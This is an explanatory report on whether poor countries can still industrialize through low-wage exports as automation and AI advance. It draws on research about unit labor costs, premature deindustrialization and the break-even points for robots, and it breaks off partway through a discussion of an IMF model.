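# Development strategies for low-income countries when cheap labor stops attracting investment

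## How did cheap labor help poor countries grow?

In export-led industrialization, a poor country sells simple goods made by low-paid workers to richer countries, then moves into more demanding industries as its firms and workers gain experience. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China all grew this way, and AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* (2025) credits the strategy with lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty since the 1960s. Textiles were nearly always the starting point, according to The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops*, because making clothes requires many workers and fairly simple machines. The strategy works only while low wages attract investors. Factories now hire fewer people than they once did, and AI and robots may make low wages even less attractive to investors. Governments that hoped to follow Korea or China therefore need to know what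 the strategy achieved and whether another could achieve the same.

### From farms to factories

The larger process is structural transformation, the movement of workers from farming into more productive industries and services. *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2026) reports that in what are now rich economies, roughly 70 percent of workers farmed in 1800 and fewer than 5 percent do today.

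When workers move from farming to more productive work, average income rises even if nobody gets better at their job. Suppose a farm worker produces $1,000 of output a year, everyone else produces $3,000, and 70 percent of workers farm. Average output is then $1,600. If a tenth of the workforce moves from farming to other work, the average rises to $1,800, a gain of one-eighth. Average output rises further if productivity in the new work keeps growing quickly, and economists long believed that factories were where this happened.

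People who leave farming need other jobs, but factories that sell only within a poor country can hire a limited number of them, because consumers there can't afford to buy much. Exporting removes that limit if the country can undercut the factories that already supply foreign customers.

### Why a low wage is not enough

What matters to an investor is unit labor cost, meaning the wages paid per unit of output:

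$$\text{unit labor cost} = \frac{\text{wage per day}}{\text{output per worker per day}}$$

Low wages alone don't guarantee a cost advantage, which also depends on how much each worker produces. AI Frontiers treats the advantage as inevitable when it compares a garment worker who earns $3 a day with an American who earns $150. The table keeps those two wages and adds invented figures for output.

| | Wage per day | Shirts per worker per day | Labor cost per shirt |
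|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | $150 | 100 | $1.50 |
| Poor country, unproductive factory | $3 | 2 | $1.50 |
| Poor country, better factory | $3 | 10 | $0.30 |

In the unproductive factory, the low wage saves the investor nothing, because each worker makes one-fiftieth as many shirts as an American worker for one-fiftieth of the pay. In the better factory, workers are still only a tenth as productive as the Americans, but labor costs a fifth as much per shirt. If the $1.20 saved per shirt covers freight, tariffs, power cuts and delays at the port, the investor has a reason to come. Pay could also rise. If we ignore those other costs, the daily wage could reach $15 before the advantage disappeared.

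High unit labor costs, meaning wages relative to productivity, help explain why so few factories moved to Africa when Chinese wages went up. *Can Africa Compete With China In Manufacturing?* (Golub, Ceglowski and colleagues, 2017) compares these costs in sub-Saharan countries with China's. African costs fell relative to China's over the 2000s, because wages rose faster than productivity in China but fell relative to productivity in the African countries. They were still very high in many of those countries, and Golub and colleagues thought most of the region unlikely to compete in labor-intensive manufacturing any time soon. A policy brief, *Can Africa Be a Manufacturing Destination?*, finds that at any given level of GDP, labor costs firms more in sub-Saharan Africa than elsewhere, with the largest difference for medium-sized and large firms. Ethiopia stood out as a possible exception.

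Labor cost is probably not the whole explanation. *The Role of Unit Labor Costs in African Manufacturing Investment*, which covers 79 countries from 1990 to 2015, finds a weaker link between relative unit labor costs and exports in Africa than in other developing regions. African exporters may have faced other obstacles that outweighed any savings on wages. Golub and colleagues also point to weaknesses in the business climate.

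### Three things at once

Where labor-intensive exports grew quickly, they earned foreign currency, employed large numbers of people with little schooling, and helped firms learn to produce better. South Korea is the standard example of a country that achieved all three. Any alternative strategy should be judged on each of these benefits, because it may provide one without the others. An oil field, for example, can earn a lot of foreign currency while employing very few people.

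Korea's most pressing problem was a shortage of foreign currency. A country that wants to industrialize must buy machines, fuel and parts abroad, and suppliers there generally want dollars. According to *From Hermit Kingdom to Miracle on the Han* (Irwin 2025), Korea's exports were about 1 percent of GDP in 1960, and its ability to import depended almost entirely on American aid. By the end of the decade, exports had passed 10 percent of GDP.

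According to the working-paper version, Irwin (2021), the United States withheld financial assistance and pressed Korea to devalue its currency. The Korean government resisted at first, but in 1964 it committed itself to promoting exports so that it could earn foreign exchange and end its dependence on aid. K-Developedia, a Korean online resource on the country's development, attributes the early export boom more to the devaluations of the early 1960s than to targeted incentives for exporters. This fits the unit labor cost explanation, because a devaluation lowers wages in dollars without changing pay in local currency.

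Asia News Network's *From $10 billion to $680 billion* lists tinned iron, plywood, textiles and wigs as South Korea's main exports in the 1960s. *A Country of Hair* (2020) recounts that wigs became the second-largest export at the height of this period. Guro-gu, a district of Seoul, grew into a factory town for textiles and wigs, and the women who came to work there had little schooling. This matters for the employment test because most people leaving a farm can't immediately take a job that requires a secondary-school certificate, but a wig factory could hire them more or less as they were. The pay was poor, but the relevant comparison, which The Argument makes, is with subsistence farming or informal service work.

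Korea moved on from wigs, shifting from textiles in the 1960s to heavy industry in the 1970s and electronics in the 1980s. According to AI Frontiers, GDP per person rose from $67 in 1953 to $33,000 in 2020. These figures do not appear to be adjusted for inflation, so they overstate the rise, though it was enormous by any measure. Besides cheap labor, AI Frontiers mentions Korea's strong economic institutions and strategic American support, and a single country's history cannot show how much each factor contributed.

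### Do firms learn by exporting?

The learning test, whether exporting makes firms better, is the hardest to check. Exporters tend to be better firms than non-exporters, but better firms are also more likely to start exporting, so a simple comparison can't show that exporting improved them.

Atkin, Khandelwal and Osman (2017), in *Exporting and Firm Performance*, chose at random which firms would have the chance to export. They worked in Fowa, an Egyptian town with hundreds of small rug workshops, most with just one man and a loom. An American nonprofit and a local dealer found foreign buyers. Out of 219 workshops making one type of flat-woven rug, the researchers picked 74 at random, and the dealer offered each an export order, in principle for 110 square meters of rugs, or about eleven weeks of work. Workshops that did well could receive further orders. The dealer was not allowed to buy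 from the other 145 during the experiment.

Profits were 16 to 26 percent higher in the workshops offered the chance to export than in the rest, depending on the measure. These figures include the roughly one-third that turned the offer down, so the effect on those that exported was larger. A master artisan employed by the researchers scored the rugs from 1 to 5 on eleven aspects of quality, such as how straight the corners were and how flat the rug lay. The average score was about 3 in the workshops without the offer and 0.79 points higher in those with it. Output per hour fell by 24 percent in the workshops with the offer, because foreign buyers wanted rugs that took longer to weave.

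Atkin and colleagues then tested whether the weavers had gained skill by exporting, or had always known how to make good rugs and had lacked customers willing to pay for them. They rented a workspace and had the firms weave an identical rug for the domestic market, with the same materials on the same loom. Weavers from the export group made better rugs and took no longer to make them. The quality of their rugs had also improved most on the points that the dealer had raised during visits. This is good evidence that the weavers had acquired skill, and that some of it came from the buyers' side.

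Atkin and colleagues are cautious about how widely their result applies. The experiment studied tiny workshops making rugs by hand, so it provides little evidence about large factories with complex products. It also cannot separate the effect of exporting from that of selling to demanding customers at home, although such customers are scarce in poor countries. And orders were hard to get. The nonprofit and the dealer needed more than two years to secure sustained business, and succeeded with only one of the four types of rug they tried.

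The experiment also shows that exporting can pass one of the three tests without passing the others. The workshops learned a good deal, but owners worked only somewhat longer hours and the number of employees stayed the same. Foreign orders brought the weavers about $156,000 in total over three and a half years, a useful sum in Fowa but negligible for Egypt.

### Was manufacturing special?

Many economists have held that factories raised productivity in poor countries in a way that other work outside farming could not. The best-known evidence came from Rodrik's *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing* (2013), which Herrendorf and colleagues later reassessed. In principle, poor countries should grow faster than rich ones because they can borrow existing technology and sell into existing markets. But as Rodrik points out in a column on the research, whole economies have caught up only when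 policies, institutions and geography were favorable. Formal manufacturing seemed to catch up even without those conditions.

The usual test relates growth in output per worker, $y$, to its starting level:

$$\Delta \log y_t = \alpha + \beta \log y_{t-1}$$

If $\beta$ is negative, countries that start further behind grow faster. This convergence is "unconditional" if it appears without adjusting for differences in institutions or policy. Rodrik estimated a rate of 2.9 percent a year across 118 countries. At that rate, a country whose factories start at a tenth of the leader's productivity would pass a third of the leader's level within 28 years, whatever the quality of its government. On this view, the catch-up didn't show in national income because poor countries had too few people working in factories.

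Herrendorf and colleagues find no such convergence in newer University of Groningen data for 68 countries between 1990 and 2018. Their estimate for manufacturing is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even for the same 48 countries over 1995–2005, the older data show poor countries' factories catching up while the Groningen data show them falling further behind, so the choice of countries or years does not explain the disagreement.

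The likely cause is how the older data count workers. They come from surveys of registered firms above a certain size, and such firms often employ people off the books. Suppose a factory has 150 workers and reports 100. Its output per worker then looks 50 percent higher than it is, and if the unreported share grows over time, productivity appears to rise even when it hasn't. When Herrendorf and colleagues drop the countries where the surveys' coverage of factory workers shrank by 9 percentage points or more, convergence in the older data is no longer statistically significant either. Rodrik had limited his claim to formal manufacturing, but unreported workers in formal firms undermine even that claim.

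Herrendorf and colleagues also find that, among 31 countries that were poor in 1990, the share of workers in manufacturing that year had essentially no correlation with later productivity growth. Leaving agriculture still brought large gains. In 1990, those gains were the same size whether workers moved into factories or into market services such as shops, transport and finance. By 2018, the gains from moving into services were larger.

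The newer data look considerably more trustworthy, and they remove much of the case that factory work in itself makes a country catch up. They are weaker evidence about export factories, because they count village tailors and furniture makers as manufacturing. They also don't weaken the argument that factory exports earn the foreign currency a country needs to pay for imports. Much of the output of market services is nontraded, meaning it is sold where it is produced, so a service like a haircut doesn't earn the dollars needed to import goods like generators.

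### Which countries are low-income?

Since July 2026, the World Bank has classified countries as low-income if their national income is $1,175 or less per person a year (*FY27 Updated Country Income Classification for Analytical Purposes*, 2026). Its list has 25 countries. Twenty-one are in Africa, including Ethiopia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Uganda, Sudan and Mozambique, and the other four are Afghanistan, North Korea, Syria and Yemen.

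The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) reports that low-income countries fell from 30 percent of all economies in 1987 to 11 percent now. Some countries left this group by exporting. Viet Nam, whose exports grew by more than 15 percent in both 2024 and 2025, has just entered the upper-middle-income group. Other moves mean less than they seem to. Togo left the low-income group in 2026 mainly because a census found fewer people than expected, which raised income per head.

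Most of the countries that people usually have in mind when they worry about automation and cheap labor are not low-income. Bangladesh, Cambodia and India are lower-middle-income, and the Philippines, known for its call centers, is now upper-middle-income. Hardly any of the 25 poorest countries built export factories on a large scale. There seems to be no exact count, but a World Bank report of October 2024 on what were then the 26 poorest economies gives a rough idea. Nearly all of them exported commodities, and two-thirds faced armed conflict or serious institutional fragility, according to The News International's *26 poorest countries in worst financial shape since 2006*. If low wages stop attracting investors, Bangladesh could lose factories it already has, while Chad or Malawi would lose the prospect of building them.

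## Were factories already creating fewer jobs before AI?

How much Chad or Malawi would lose because of AI depends on how many factory jobs they could have expected without it. There was already reason to expect fewer than South Korea had. In much of the world outside Asia, manufacturing's share of jobs has recently started to fall at a much lower income than in the countries that industrialized first, and usually from a lower peak. Economists call this premature deindustrialization. They disagree about its cause, and it may not have happened in the poorest countries.

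Some deindustrialization is normal. As a country grows richer, its factories at first draw workers off farms. Later, people spend more of their income on services, factories need fewer workers to make the same goods, and manufacturing's share of jobs declines. Plotted against income, the share forms a hump. In recent decades, both the height of the hump and the income level at which it peaks have changed.

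### A lower and earlier peak

The standard evidence comes from Rodrik (2015), in *Premature deindustrialization*, who followed 42 rich and poor countries from around 1950 to the early 2010s. He related manufacturing's share of jobs or output, $s$, to population, $P$, and income per person, $y$:

$$s_{it} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln P_{it} + \beta_2 (\ln P_{it})^2 + \beta_3 \ln y_{it} + \beta_4 (\ln y_{it})^2 + \gamma_i + \varphi_T + \varepsilon_{it}$$

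The subscripts $i$ and $t$ stand for country and year. The constant $\gamma_i$ for each country accounts for lasting differences such as geography. If $\beta_3$ is positive and $\beta_4$ is negative, the share rises and then falls with income, peaking where $\ln y = -\beta_3 / 2\beta_4$. The constant $\varphi_T$ for each decade measures how far the whole curve has moved since the 1950s for reasons other than changes in income and population.

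After 2000, the average country's share of workers in factories was 11.7 percentage points lower than its income and population would have implied in the 1950s. Rodrik checked this against a second dataset, which covers up to 87 countries but starts only in 1970. That dataset shows a drop of 6.5 points since the 1970s, compared with 7.3 points in the main dataset over the same period.

To see whether the peak had also moved to a lower income, he let the income terms differ before and after 1990.

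| | Before 1990 | After 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak share of jobs | 21.5% | 18.9% |
| Income per person at that peak | $11,048 | $4,273 |
| Peak share of output, at constant prices | 27.9% | 24.1% |
| Income per person at that peak | $47,099 | $20,537 |

These incomes are in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries, so they aren't comparable with the World Bank's $1,175 threshold. The peak share of jobs fell by less than three percentage points, but countries reached it at about 40 percent of the earlier income. The result for jobs is statistically solid, but the result for output is much less certain because income at the earlier peak could plausibly have been anywhere from about $20,000 to $112,000.

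Individual countries show the same shift more sharply. Factory jobs peaked in Britain and Sweden in 1961, and in Italy in 1980, at incomes of around $14,000. In India and many African countries, they seem to have peaked at around $700. *Four shades of deindustrialization* (Haverkamp and Clara, 2019) points out that Rodrik located these peaks by eye, so they are better treated as illustrations than as estimates. *Premature De-industrialization*, a 2014 Center for Global Development blog post, finds a similar shift for industry as a whole, which is broader than manufacturing. Comparing countries in 1988, industry's share of jobs peaked at 30.5 percent, at an income of $21,700. In 2010, it peaked at 21 percent, at $12,200. The set of countries changed between those years, which could account for part of the difference.

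### Why jobs fell more than output

Rodrik measured manufacturing in three ways, and the results differ a great deal. Between the 1950s and the years after 2000, its share of jobs fell by 11.7 points, its share of output at current prices by 8.5 points, and its share of output at constant prices by only 3.5 points. (Constant prices value every year's goods at the prices of one chosen year, so they track quantities.)

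Factories can need fewer workers even as they sell more goods. Suppose 100 workers make all the manufactured goods in a country that trades very little. Their productivity doubles, and competition halves the price of their goods relative to everything else. If customers bought twice as much, all 100 workers would keep their jobs. But a family with a refrigerator rarely buys a second one just because the price has halved. If customers buy only 40 percent more, the factories need 70 workers.

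Output at constant prices has then risen by 40 percent, while jobs have fallen by 30 percent. Output at current prices has also fallen by 30 percent, because 40 percent more goods are selling at half the price.

Whether faster productivity growth in factories than elsewhere reduces their share of jobs depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. This is roughly the percentage by which purchases of manufactured goods rise, relative to purchases of other things, when their relative price falls by 1 percent. In an economy like the one in the example, the share falls whenever $\sigma$ is below one. The example's value is about 0.5.

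Rich countries fit this account fairly well. In the United States, the relative price of manufactured goods has fallen by more than half since the early 1960s. Manufacturing employed about a quarter of American workers in the 1950s and employs less than a tenth now, yet its share of GDP at constant prices has barely changed.

For a poor country, losing factory jobs may matter more than losing factory output. According to the World Economic Forum's *Should emerging markets still focus on manufacturing?* (2015), a country's past factory employment predicts its later prosperity much better than its past factory output does. That relationship may have weakened, since Herrendorf and colleagues found essentially no link between factory employment in 1990 and later productivity growth among countries that were poor that year.

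### How a country imports deindustrialization

The refrigerator example doesn't apply to a small country that trades freely. Its factories are too small to affect the world price, so when they become more productive, they can sell the extra output abroad without lowering the price, and they hire more workers. Rapid productivity growth at home therefore can't explain why such a country would lose factory jobs.

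In Rodrik's model, the change in a small country's factory job share is

$$\Delta s = k\,(\hat p_m + \hat\theta_m - \hat\theta_n)$$

where $k$ is a positive number, $\hat p_m$ is the growth in the price of manufactured goods relative to other goods, and $\hat\theta_m$ and $\hat\theta_n$ are productivity growth in factories and in the rest of the economy. Suppose that factories abroad are improving quickly and the relative price of manufactured goods falls by 3 percent a year. A country whose factories improve 2 points faster than the rest of its economy will still lose factory jobs, because the price is falling faster than its factories are pulling ahead. The country has in effect imported deindustrialization from abroad.

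The price of manufactured goods inside a country can fall because machines improve in rich countries, China exports more, or the government cuts tariffs on imports. Latin America faced all three. Its governments had built up industries behind trade barriers in the 1950s and 1960s, and most opened their markets in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Commodity booms made matters worse in both Latin America and Africa by raising the returns to other work.

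The table shows the change in manufacturing's share that income and population do not explain, from the 1950s (the 1960s for Africa) to the years after 2000.

| | Share of jobs (points) | Share of output at constant prices (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | −9.6 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| Latin America | −13.1 | −10.1 |
| Asia | +0.4 (not significant) | +4.4 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa without Mauritius | −3.5 | −4.2 |

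Asia largely escaped the decline because its factories were competitive enough to gain from open markets. In the model, their productivity grew faster than the price of their goods fell. China's share of the world's manufacturing output rose from 2 percent in 1990 to 18 percent in 2013. Mauritius, a strong exporter of manufactured goods, had a similar advantage, and the African group shows no decline when Mauritius is included.

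Exporting manufactured goods did more to protect manufacturing's share of output than its share of jobs. In countries where manufactured goods made up more than three-quarters of exports, manufacturing's share of output held steady, while in the others it fell by 12.3 percentage points. Its share of jobs fell in both groups, by 8.9 points in the first and 12.0 in the second. In the larger dataset, the two groups lost jobs at almost the same rate. A country could therefore succeed as an exporter and still have fewer factory workers than earlier exporters had.

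Rodrik uses regressions to measure the shift and a model to narrow down its possible causes, but he does not claim to have proved what caused it. He concludes that technology mattered most in rich countries and trade mattered more in developing ones. The two causes overlap, because better technology abroad is one reason world prices fell.

### Which jobs went

The losses fell mainly on people with little education. In a sample of 40 mostly rich countries, Rodrik found that manufacturing's share of low-skilled employment fell by 4 percentage points between 1995 and 2009, while its share of more skilled employment hardly changed.

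Kunst (2019), in *Premature Deindustrialization through the Lens of Occupations*, studied the same question in 125 countries, using censuses and household surveys from 1960 to 2014. He also found that factory employment peaked earlier in countries' development after 1990, although in his data the peak share of jobs stayed at about 16 percent. Almost all of the change came from machine operators, laborers and clerks. Before 1990, the share of workers who were factory machine operators rose with a country's income, reaching about 7 percent in the richest countries. After 1990, it peaked at 3.9 percent and then declined at higher incomes. The pattern for craftsmen, such as the mechanics who repair looms, was nearly the same in both periods.

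The disappearing jobs were unusually valuable to people leaving farms. Laborers and machine operators needed little schooling, yet about 84 percent of them worked for a wage, compared with 57 percent of workers outside manufacturing. Many craftsmen, by contrast, worked for themselves. In the earliest surveys from 12 countries, people without a full primary education earned about a third more in manufacturing than in other industries, but across a larger group of 88 countries, that advantage shrank by roughly 3 percentage points per decade.

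There may have been political costs too. In his working-paper version, Rodrik suggests that factory workers formed the unions and mass parties that bargained with elites over democracy, and that street vendors and other informal workers find this much harder. He presents the idea as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

Kunst attributes the losses to automation by computers and digitally controlled machines. Occupations with more routine tasks declined earlier on average, but craftsmen were an exception. They scored higher for routine work than machine operators or laborers did, yet their jobs did not disappear early. Kunst argues that older machines had been replacing craftsmen long before computers arrived. That is plausible, but it means that routine work alone does not explain which jobs were lost.

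Kunst's most encouraging result is that countries with incomes below roughly $9,000 per person in 2011 dollars had more factory jobs after 1990 than countries at the same income had before. Seven of the ten countries with the largest gains in operators, laborers and clerks had been low-income in 1990, including Cambodia and Ethiopia. Kunst argues that a country's first modern factories replace artisans' workshops and need many unskilled workers, and that labor-saving machines later reduce that need.

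Kunst's result seems to conflict with Rodrik's finding for Africa. Kunst covers many more poor countries, which is a good reason to take his result seriously, but he has few surveys from before 1990 to compare with the recent ones. His low-income group is also broader than today's because it included China in 1990.

### Did the jobs vanish or move?

*The importance of manufacturing in economic development* (Haraguchi, Cheng and Smeets, 2016), a working paper from the UN's industrial development agency, argues that manufacturing in the developing world became concentrated in a few countries but did not shrink overall.

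The argument depends on the difference between the average of countries' factory employment shares and the share for all their workers combined. In a hypothetical developing world, one large country has 90 percent of all workers and nine small ones share the rest. Every country starts with 15 percent of its workers in factories. The share then rises to 17 percent in the large country and falls to 10 percent in each small one. The average across the ten countries drops to 10.7 percent, although the share of all workers in factories rises to 16.3 percent.

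After 1990, manufacturing's average share of GDP fell among countries that had not become rich by 2013. Its share of their combined GDP did not fall, and its share of their combined employment rose. Part of the rise in employment depends on how statisticians count Chinese factory workers. In an alternative series that includes fewer of them, manufacturing's share of combined employment was flat between 1990 and 2010. By two standard measures, manufacturing output became concentrated in fewer countries from the early 1990s.

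Haraguchi and colleagues also examined developing countries that grew by at least 7 percent a year for 25 years. Among countries with at least a million people, eight did so before 1990 and eight after. In both periods, manufacturing was the fastest-growing part of the economy in six of the eight. Rapid growth and rapid industrialization therefore still went together, but because the study selected only successful countries, it cannot show how many others tried to industrialize and failed. Haraguchi and colleagues also cite research finding that manufacturing drove growth in recent decades only where people had at least seven or eight years of schooling, which would be a serious obstacle for many low-income countries.

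The totals don't contradict Rodrik's results, which also describe manufacturing moving to East Asia. The disagreement matters mostly for what happens next. If China took the jobs, poorer countries could take them over as China moves into more advanced industries, as Haraguchi and colleagues expect. Kunst doubts that they will get many, because machines now do much of the work that unskilled operators used to do. His evidence on occupations favors his view, since competition from China alone would not easily explain why operators and laborers lost ground while craftsmen did not.

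### Africa's new factory jobs

More recent figures show manufacturing's share of employment rising in Africa. In *A manufacturing renaissance?*, Kruse, Mensah and colleagues (2021) compiled data for 51 countries from 1990 to 2018, including 18 in sub-Saharan Africa. Manufacturing employed 7.2 percent of workers in the average African country in both 1990 and 2010, and 8.4 percent by 2018. After adjusting for income and population and leaving out Mauritius, they estimate that the share was 1.9 percentage points higher in the 2010s than in the 1990s. That would reverse more than half of the decline Rodrik found between 1960 and 2010. But the increase disappears when they restrict the data to the countries Rodrik studied.

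The numbers are also rough. For Ethiopia, one survey shows factory employment growing by 2.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2013, while a survey of small firms from 2006 to 2014 implies 14.6 percent. Kruse and colleagues had to combine several sources to estimate growth.

Even if the increase is real, the new jobs differ from those that Korea created. Kruse and colleagues subtracted the workers in registered firms from each country's total manufacturing employment. The remainder, which they attribute to small unregistered businesses, accounts for the growth in Africa's manufacturing jobs. These businesses seem to sell mainly to local customers. Productivity in African manufacturing grew by only 0.1 percent a year in the 2010s, and manufacturing's share of output at constant prices slipped from 11.4 to 10.9 percent. By the tests of the previous section, the growth of these businesses provided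 employment but little export income or learning.

*Africa's Manufacturing Puzzle* (Diao, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) examines firms in Tanzania and Ethiopia. According to Kruse and colleagues' summary of an earlier version, most of the job growth occurred in businesses that official surveys leave out. Economists usually cite the study for its finding that large firms became more productive without hiring much, while small firms hired without becoming more productive. The regional figures support the finding about small firms, but the one about large firms needs some qualification in Ethiopia, where official censuses show employment in large and medium-sized factories growing by 15.3 percent a year between 2010 and 2015, although from a low base.

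Bangladesh may have had the opposite experience. A common claim is that its garment exports tripled between 2010 and 2024 while the number of garment workers stayed flat. If so, exports per worker rose by about 8 percent a year, though some of that increase would reflect higher prices. The available data can't confirm that garment employment stayed flat. Kruse and colleagues find that manufacturing as a whole employed a growing share of Bangladeshi workers between 2010 and 2018, so if garment factories weren't adding workers, other manufacturers must have been. Kunst also found Bangladesh's surveys hard to trust because they show craftsmen replacing machine operators and laborers implausibly fast. Without a consistent count of garment workers, the claim is weak evidence that exports no longer create jobs.

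None of the cross-country datasets runs past 2018, so recent advances in AI cannot have caused the patterns in them. By then, a low-income country could still expect to add factory jobs, but probably not to employ as large a share of its workers in factories as Korea or Italy once did. The jobs that poor countries were still gaining, such as operating simple machines, were the kind that middle-income countries had already begun to lose. How long poor countries can keep gaining them depends largely on when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker who earns a few dollars a day.

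## When does a machine cost less than a low-wage worker?

Whether a machine costs less than a low-wage worker depends on where the machine is. A factory owner in Malawi compares a machine there with Malawian workers, who are usually far cheaper. A foreign clothing brand compares a machine in its own country with the cost of Malawian workers plus shipping. The machine can become the cheaper choice for the brand many years before it does for the factory owner.

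### Replacing a worker on the spot

A firm saves money by automating a task when the machine costs less per unit of output than the wages it replaces. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a blog post from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, gives a stylized example in which owning and running a robot that does one worker's job costs $50,000 a year. In Seattle, that worker costs $65,000 a year, so the robot saves the firm $15,000. In Lilongwe, Malawi's capital, the worker costs $2,000, so using the robot would cost the firm $48,000 more.

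The example assumes that both workers produce the same amount, which probably overstates how much the worker in Lilongwe produces. If workers there each produced a tenth as much as the American, the robot would replace ten of them and save $20,000 in wages, still far less than it costs. It would break even only if each worker produced a twenty-fifth as much as the American.

The robot may also cost more to own and run in Malawi. Coefficient Giving points to higher interest rates in poor countries and to shortages of reliable electricity, internet connections and managers who can reorganize a factory. Africa bought about 0.2 percent of the robots sold worldwide in 2015, although it produced about 3 percent of world GDP, according to the London research institute ODI (2018). If wages never rose, the robot's cost would take about 20 years to fall from $50,000 to $2,000, even at 15 percent a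 year.

### Competing with a machine in the buyer's country

An exporter has to win a different comparison. Let $w$ be the wage cost of making one item by hand in a poor country and $d$ the cost of delivering it, including freight, tariffs and delay. (Delay is costly because a retailer that orders months ahead often ends up with stock it can't sell.) Let $m$ be the cost of making the same item with machines near the customer. Ignoring materials, which we can assume cost the same in both places, the buyer saves money by switching to machines when

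$$m < w + d$$

Suppose wages come to $1.20 per item and delivery to $0.90, while automated production starts at $4.00 per item and its cost falls 15 percent a year. These figures are invented for illustration.

| Years from now | Automated cost per item | Highest wage cost per item that still wins the order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.00 | $3.10 |
| 2 | $2.89 | $1.99 |
| 4 | $2.09 | $1.19 |
| 6 | $1.51 | $0.61 |
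| 8 | $1.09 | $0.19 |
| 10 | $0.79 | none |

The handmade item costs $2.10 delivered, so the machine becomes cheaper after about four years. If the workers' pay were cut in half, the item would cost $1.50 and the machine would become cheaper after about six years. Even if the workers were unpaid, they would lose the order in the tenth year, because delivery alone costs $0.90.

If $m_0$ is today's automated cost and $g$ is the rate at which it falls each year, the number of years until the switch is

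$$t = \frac{\ln\left(m_0/(w+d)\right)}{-\ln(1-g)}$$

The result is very sensitive to $g$. If the cost of automated production fell by only 6 percent a year, the machine would become the cheaper option after about 10 years at the original wage and 16 years at half that wage. Halving delivery costs in the original example would also delay the switch by about a year and a half, without cutting wages.

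The last column of the table is in effect a ceiling on wages, and it falls every year. It drops from $1.19 in year four to $0.61 in year six, so workers would have to produce about twice as much per day to keep the same pay. Korea's exporters could raise wages as their workers became more productive, but in this example the falling cost of machines offsets the productivity gains that would otherwise allow raises.

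Buying the same machines might not save the poor country's factory. If the machines cost as much to run there as in the buyer's country, the factory still has to pay $0.90 for delivery. It would need cheaper power, cheaper materials or customers nearby to offset that cost. A country can therefore lose investment because of automation elsewhere, and automating its own factories may not bring that investment back.

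In 2018, ODI made a similar comparison for furniture. It projected that robots in the United States would become cheaper than American workers in 2023 and cheaper than Kenyan workers in 2033, while robots in Kenya would become cheaper than Kenyan workers in 2034. ODI concluded that African countries had roughly a decade to build up industries that were automating slowly. The relevant date is 2034 for furniture sold in Nairobi and 2033 at the latest for furniture sold in the United States, since ODI's chart leaves out the cost of freight from Kenya, which would bring the date forward. The exact years deserve little weight because they are extrapolations.

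### How better technology can make a country poorer

In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) extend the argument from a single product to a whole country. They worry that AI could reduce the world's need for workers and natural resources, and concentrate profits in a few firms and countries.

The first worry is labor-saving technology, which Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2021) define in *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth* as technology that makes wages fall. If labor's share of income shrinks but total income grows enough, workers can still be better paid.

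In Korinek and Stiglitz's simplest model, a poor country has workers but no capital. It exports labor-intensive parts, which rich countries combine with capital to make consumer goods:

$$Y = K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $Y$ is world output, $K$ is capital and $L$ is all the world's workers. Labor receives the share $1-\alpha$, so each worker earns $w = (1-\alpha)Y/L$. For the poor country, this wage is also its terms of trade, meaning the price of its exports relative to its imports. Automation raises $\alpha$, because capital takes over part of what labor did. The effect on the wage is

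$$\frac{dw}{d\alpha} = \frac{Y}{L}\left[(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{K}{L} - 1\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is a productivity effect, since the world produces more and some of the gain reaches workers. The $-1$ is a displacement effect, since workers receive a smaller share of that output. Which effect is larger depends on the amount of capital per worker.

Suppose $\alpha$, capital's share of income, rises from 0.4 to 0.5. If the world has three units of capital per worker, in the model's units, output rises by 12 percent but wages fall by 7 percent. With ten units per worker, output rises by 26 percent and wages rise by 5 percent. When capital is plentiful, using it for more tasks raises output so much that workers earn more even with a smaller share.

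In the first case, the poor country also becomes 7 percent poorer. Its workers make as many parts as before, but each part buys fewer imports. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of a country that exports textiles and imports food. If its people already live close to subsistence, worse terms of trade could push them below it. The same technology benefits a country that owns enough capital, and Korinek and Stiglitz think China may have developed far enough to benefit.

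A government can in principle tax the winners from a new technology and compensate the losers, but only if the winners are within its jurisdiction. Korinek and colleagues point out that the winners live abroad when a country's terms of trade get worse. The researchers therefore look to international tax and competition rules as well as domestic policy.

These results assume a fixed amount of capital. Over time, higher returns encourage more investment, and the added capital raises demand for workers. If labor and capital are the only inputs and the return on capital goes back to its old level, workers must end up better off. But if production also needs an input that is hard to expand, such as land, minerals or skilled labor, the owners of that input may capture more than the total gain, leaving unskilled workers worse off even in the long run. If machines can do everything that workers do,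 the return on capital determines the wage, much as the machine did in the table.

The second worry concerns countries that export raw materials. If AI helps producers use less oil or metal, these countries' terms of trade worsen for the same reason. But automation that replaces workers has the opposite effect, at least at first. World output rises, which raises demand for materials, and in Korinek and Stiglitz's model the owners of natural resources gain. Since nearly all low-income countries export commodities, this gain could partly offset their lost chance to build factories, although mine owners would receive it before people looking for factory work did.

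The third worry is winner-takes-all markets. An AI program is expensive to create but costs almost nothing to copy, so one firm can serve a large market, and the data it collects from users helps it stay ahead of competitors. Korinek and Stiglitz expect the resulting rents to go to a few "superstar countries." They also note that governments in rich countries used to fund much basic research and make it freely available, whereas private companies now hold a lot of the knowledge about AI. A poor country could lose even if its export prices never fell, because it could pay high prices for AI services and find it harder to learn to build its own.

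Korinek and Stiglitz show that these losses are possible but don't estimate their size. They also stress how uncertain the pace of AI progress is.

### Where the investment goes

Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, quantify a related model with a rich economy and a poor one. The two differ only in how much they can produce from the same inputs. GDP per person is 15 times higher in the rich economy. Both use workers, ordinary capital such as buildings, and "robots," which here include AI and other automation. Alonso and colleagues then double the productivity of robots in both economies.

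Firms in the rich economy already use more robots because their workers cost more. With $Z$ for robots, $L$ for workers and $w$ for wages, and the subscripts $A$ and $D$ for the advanced and developing economies,

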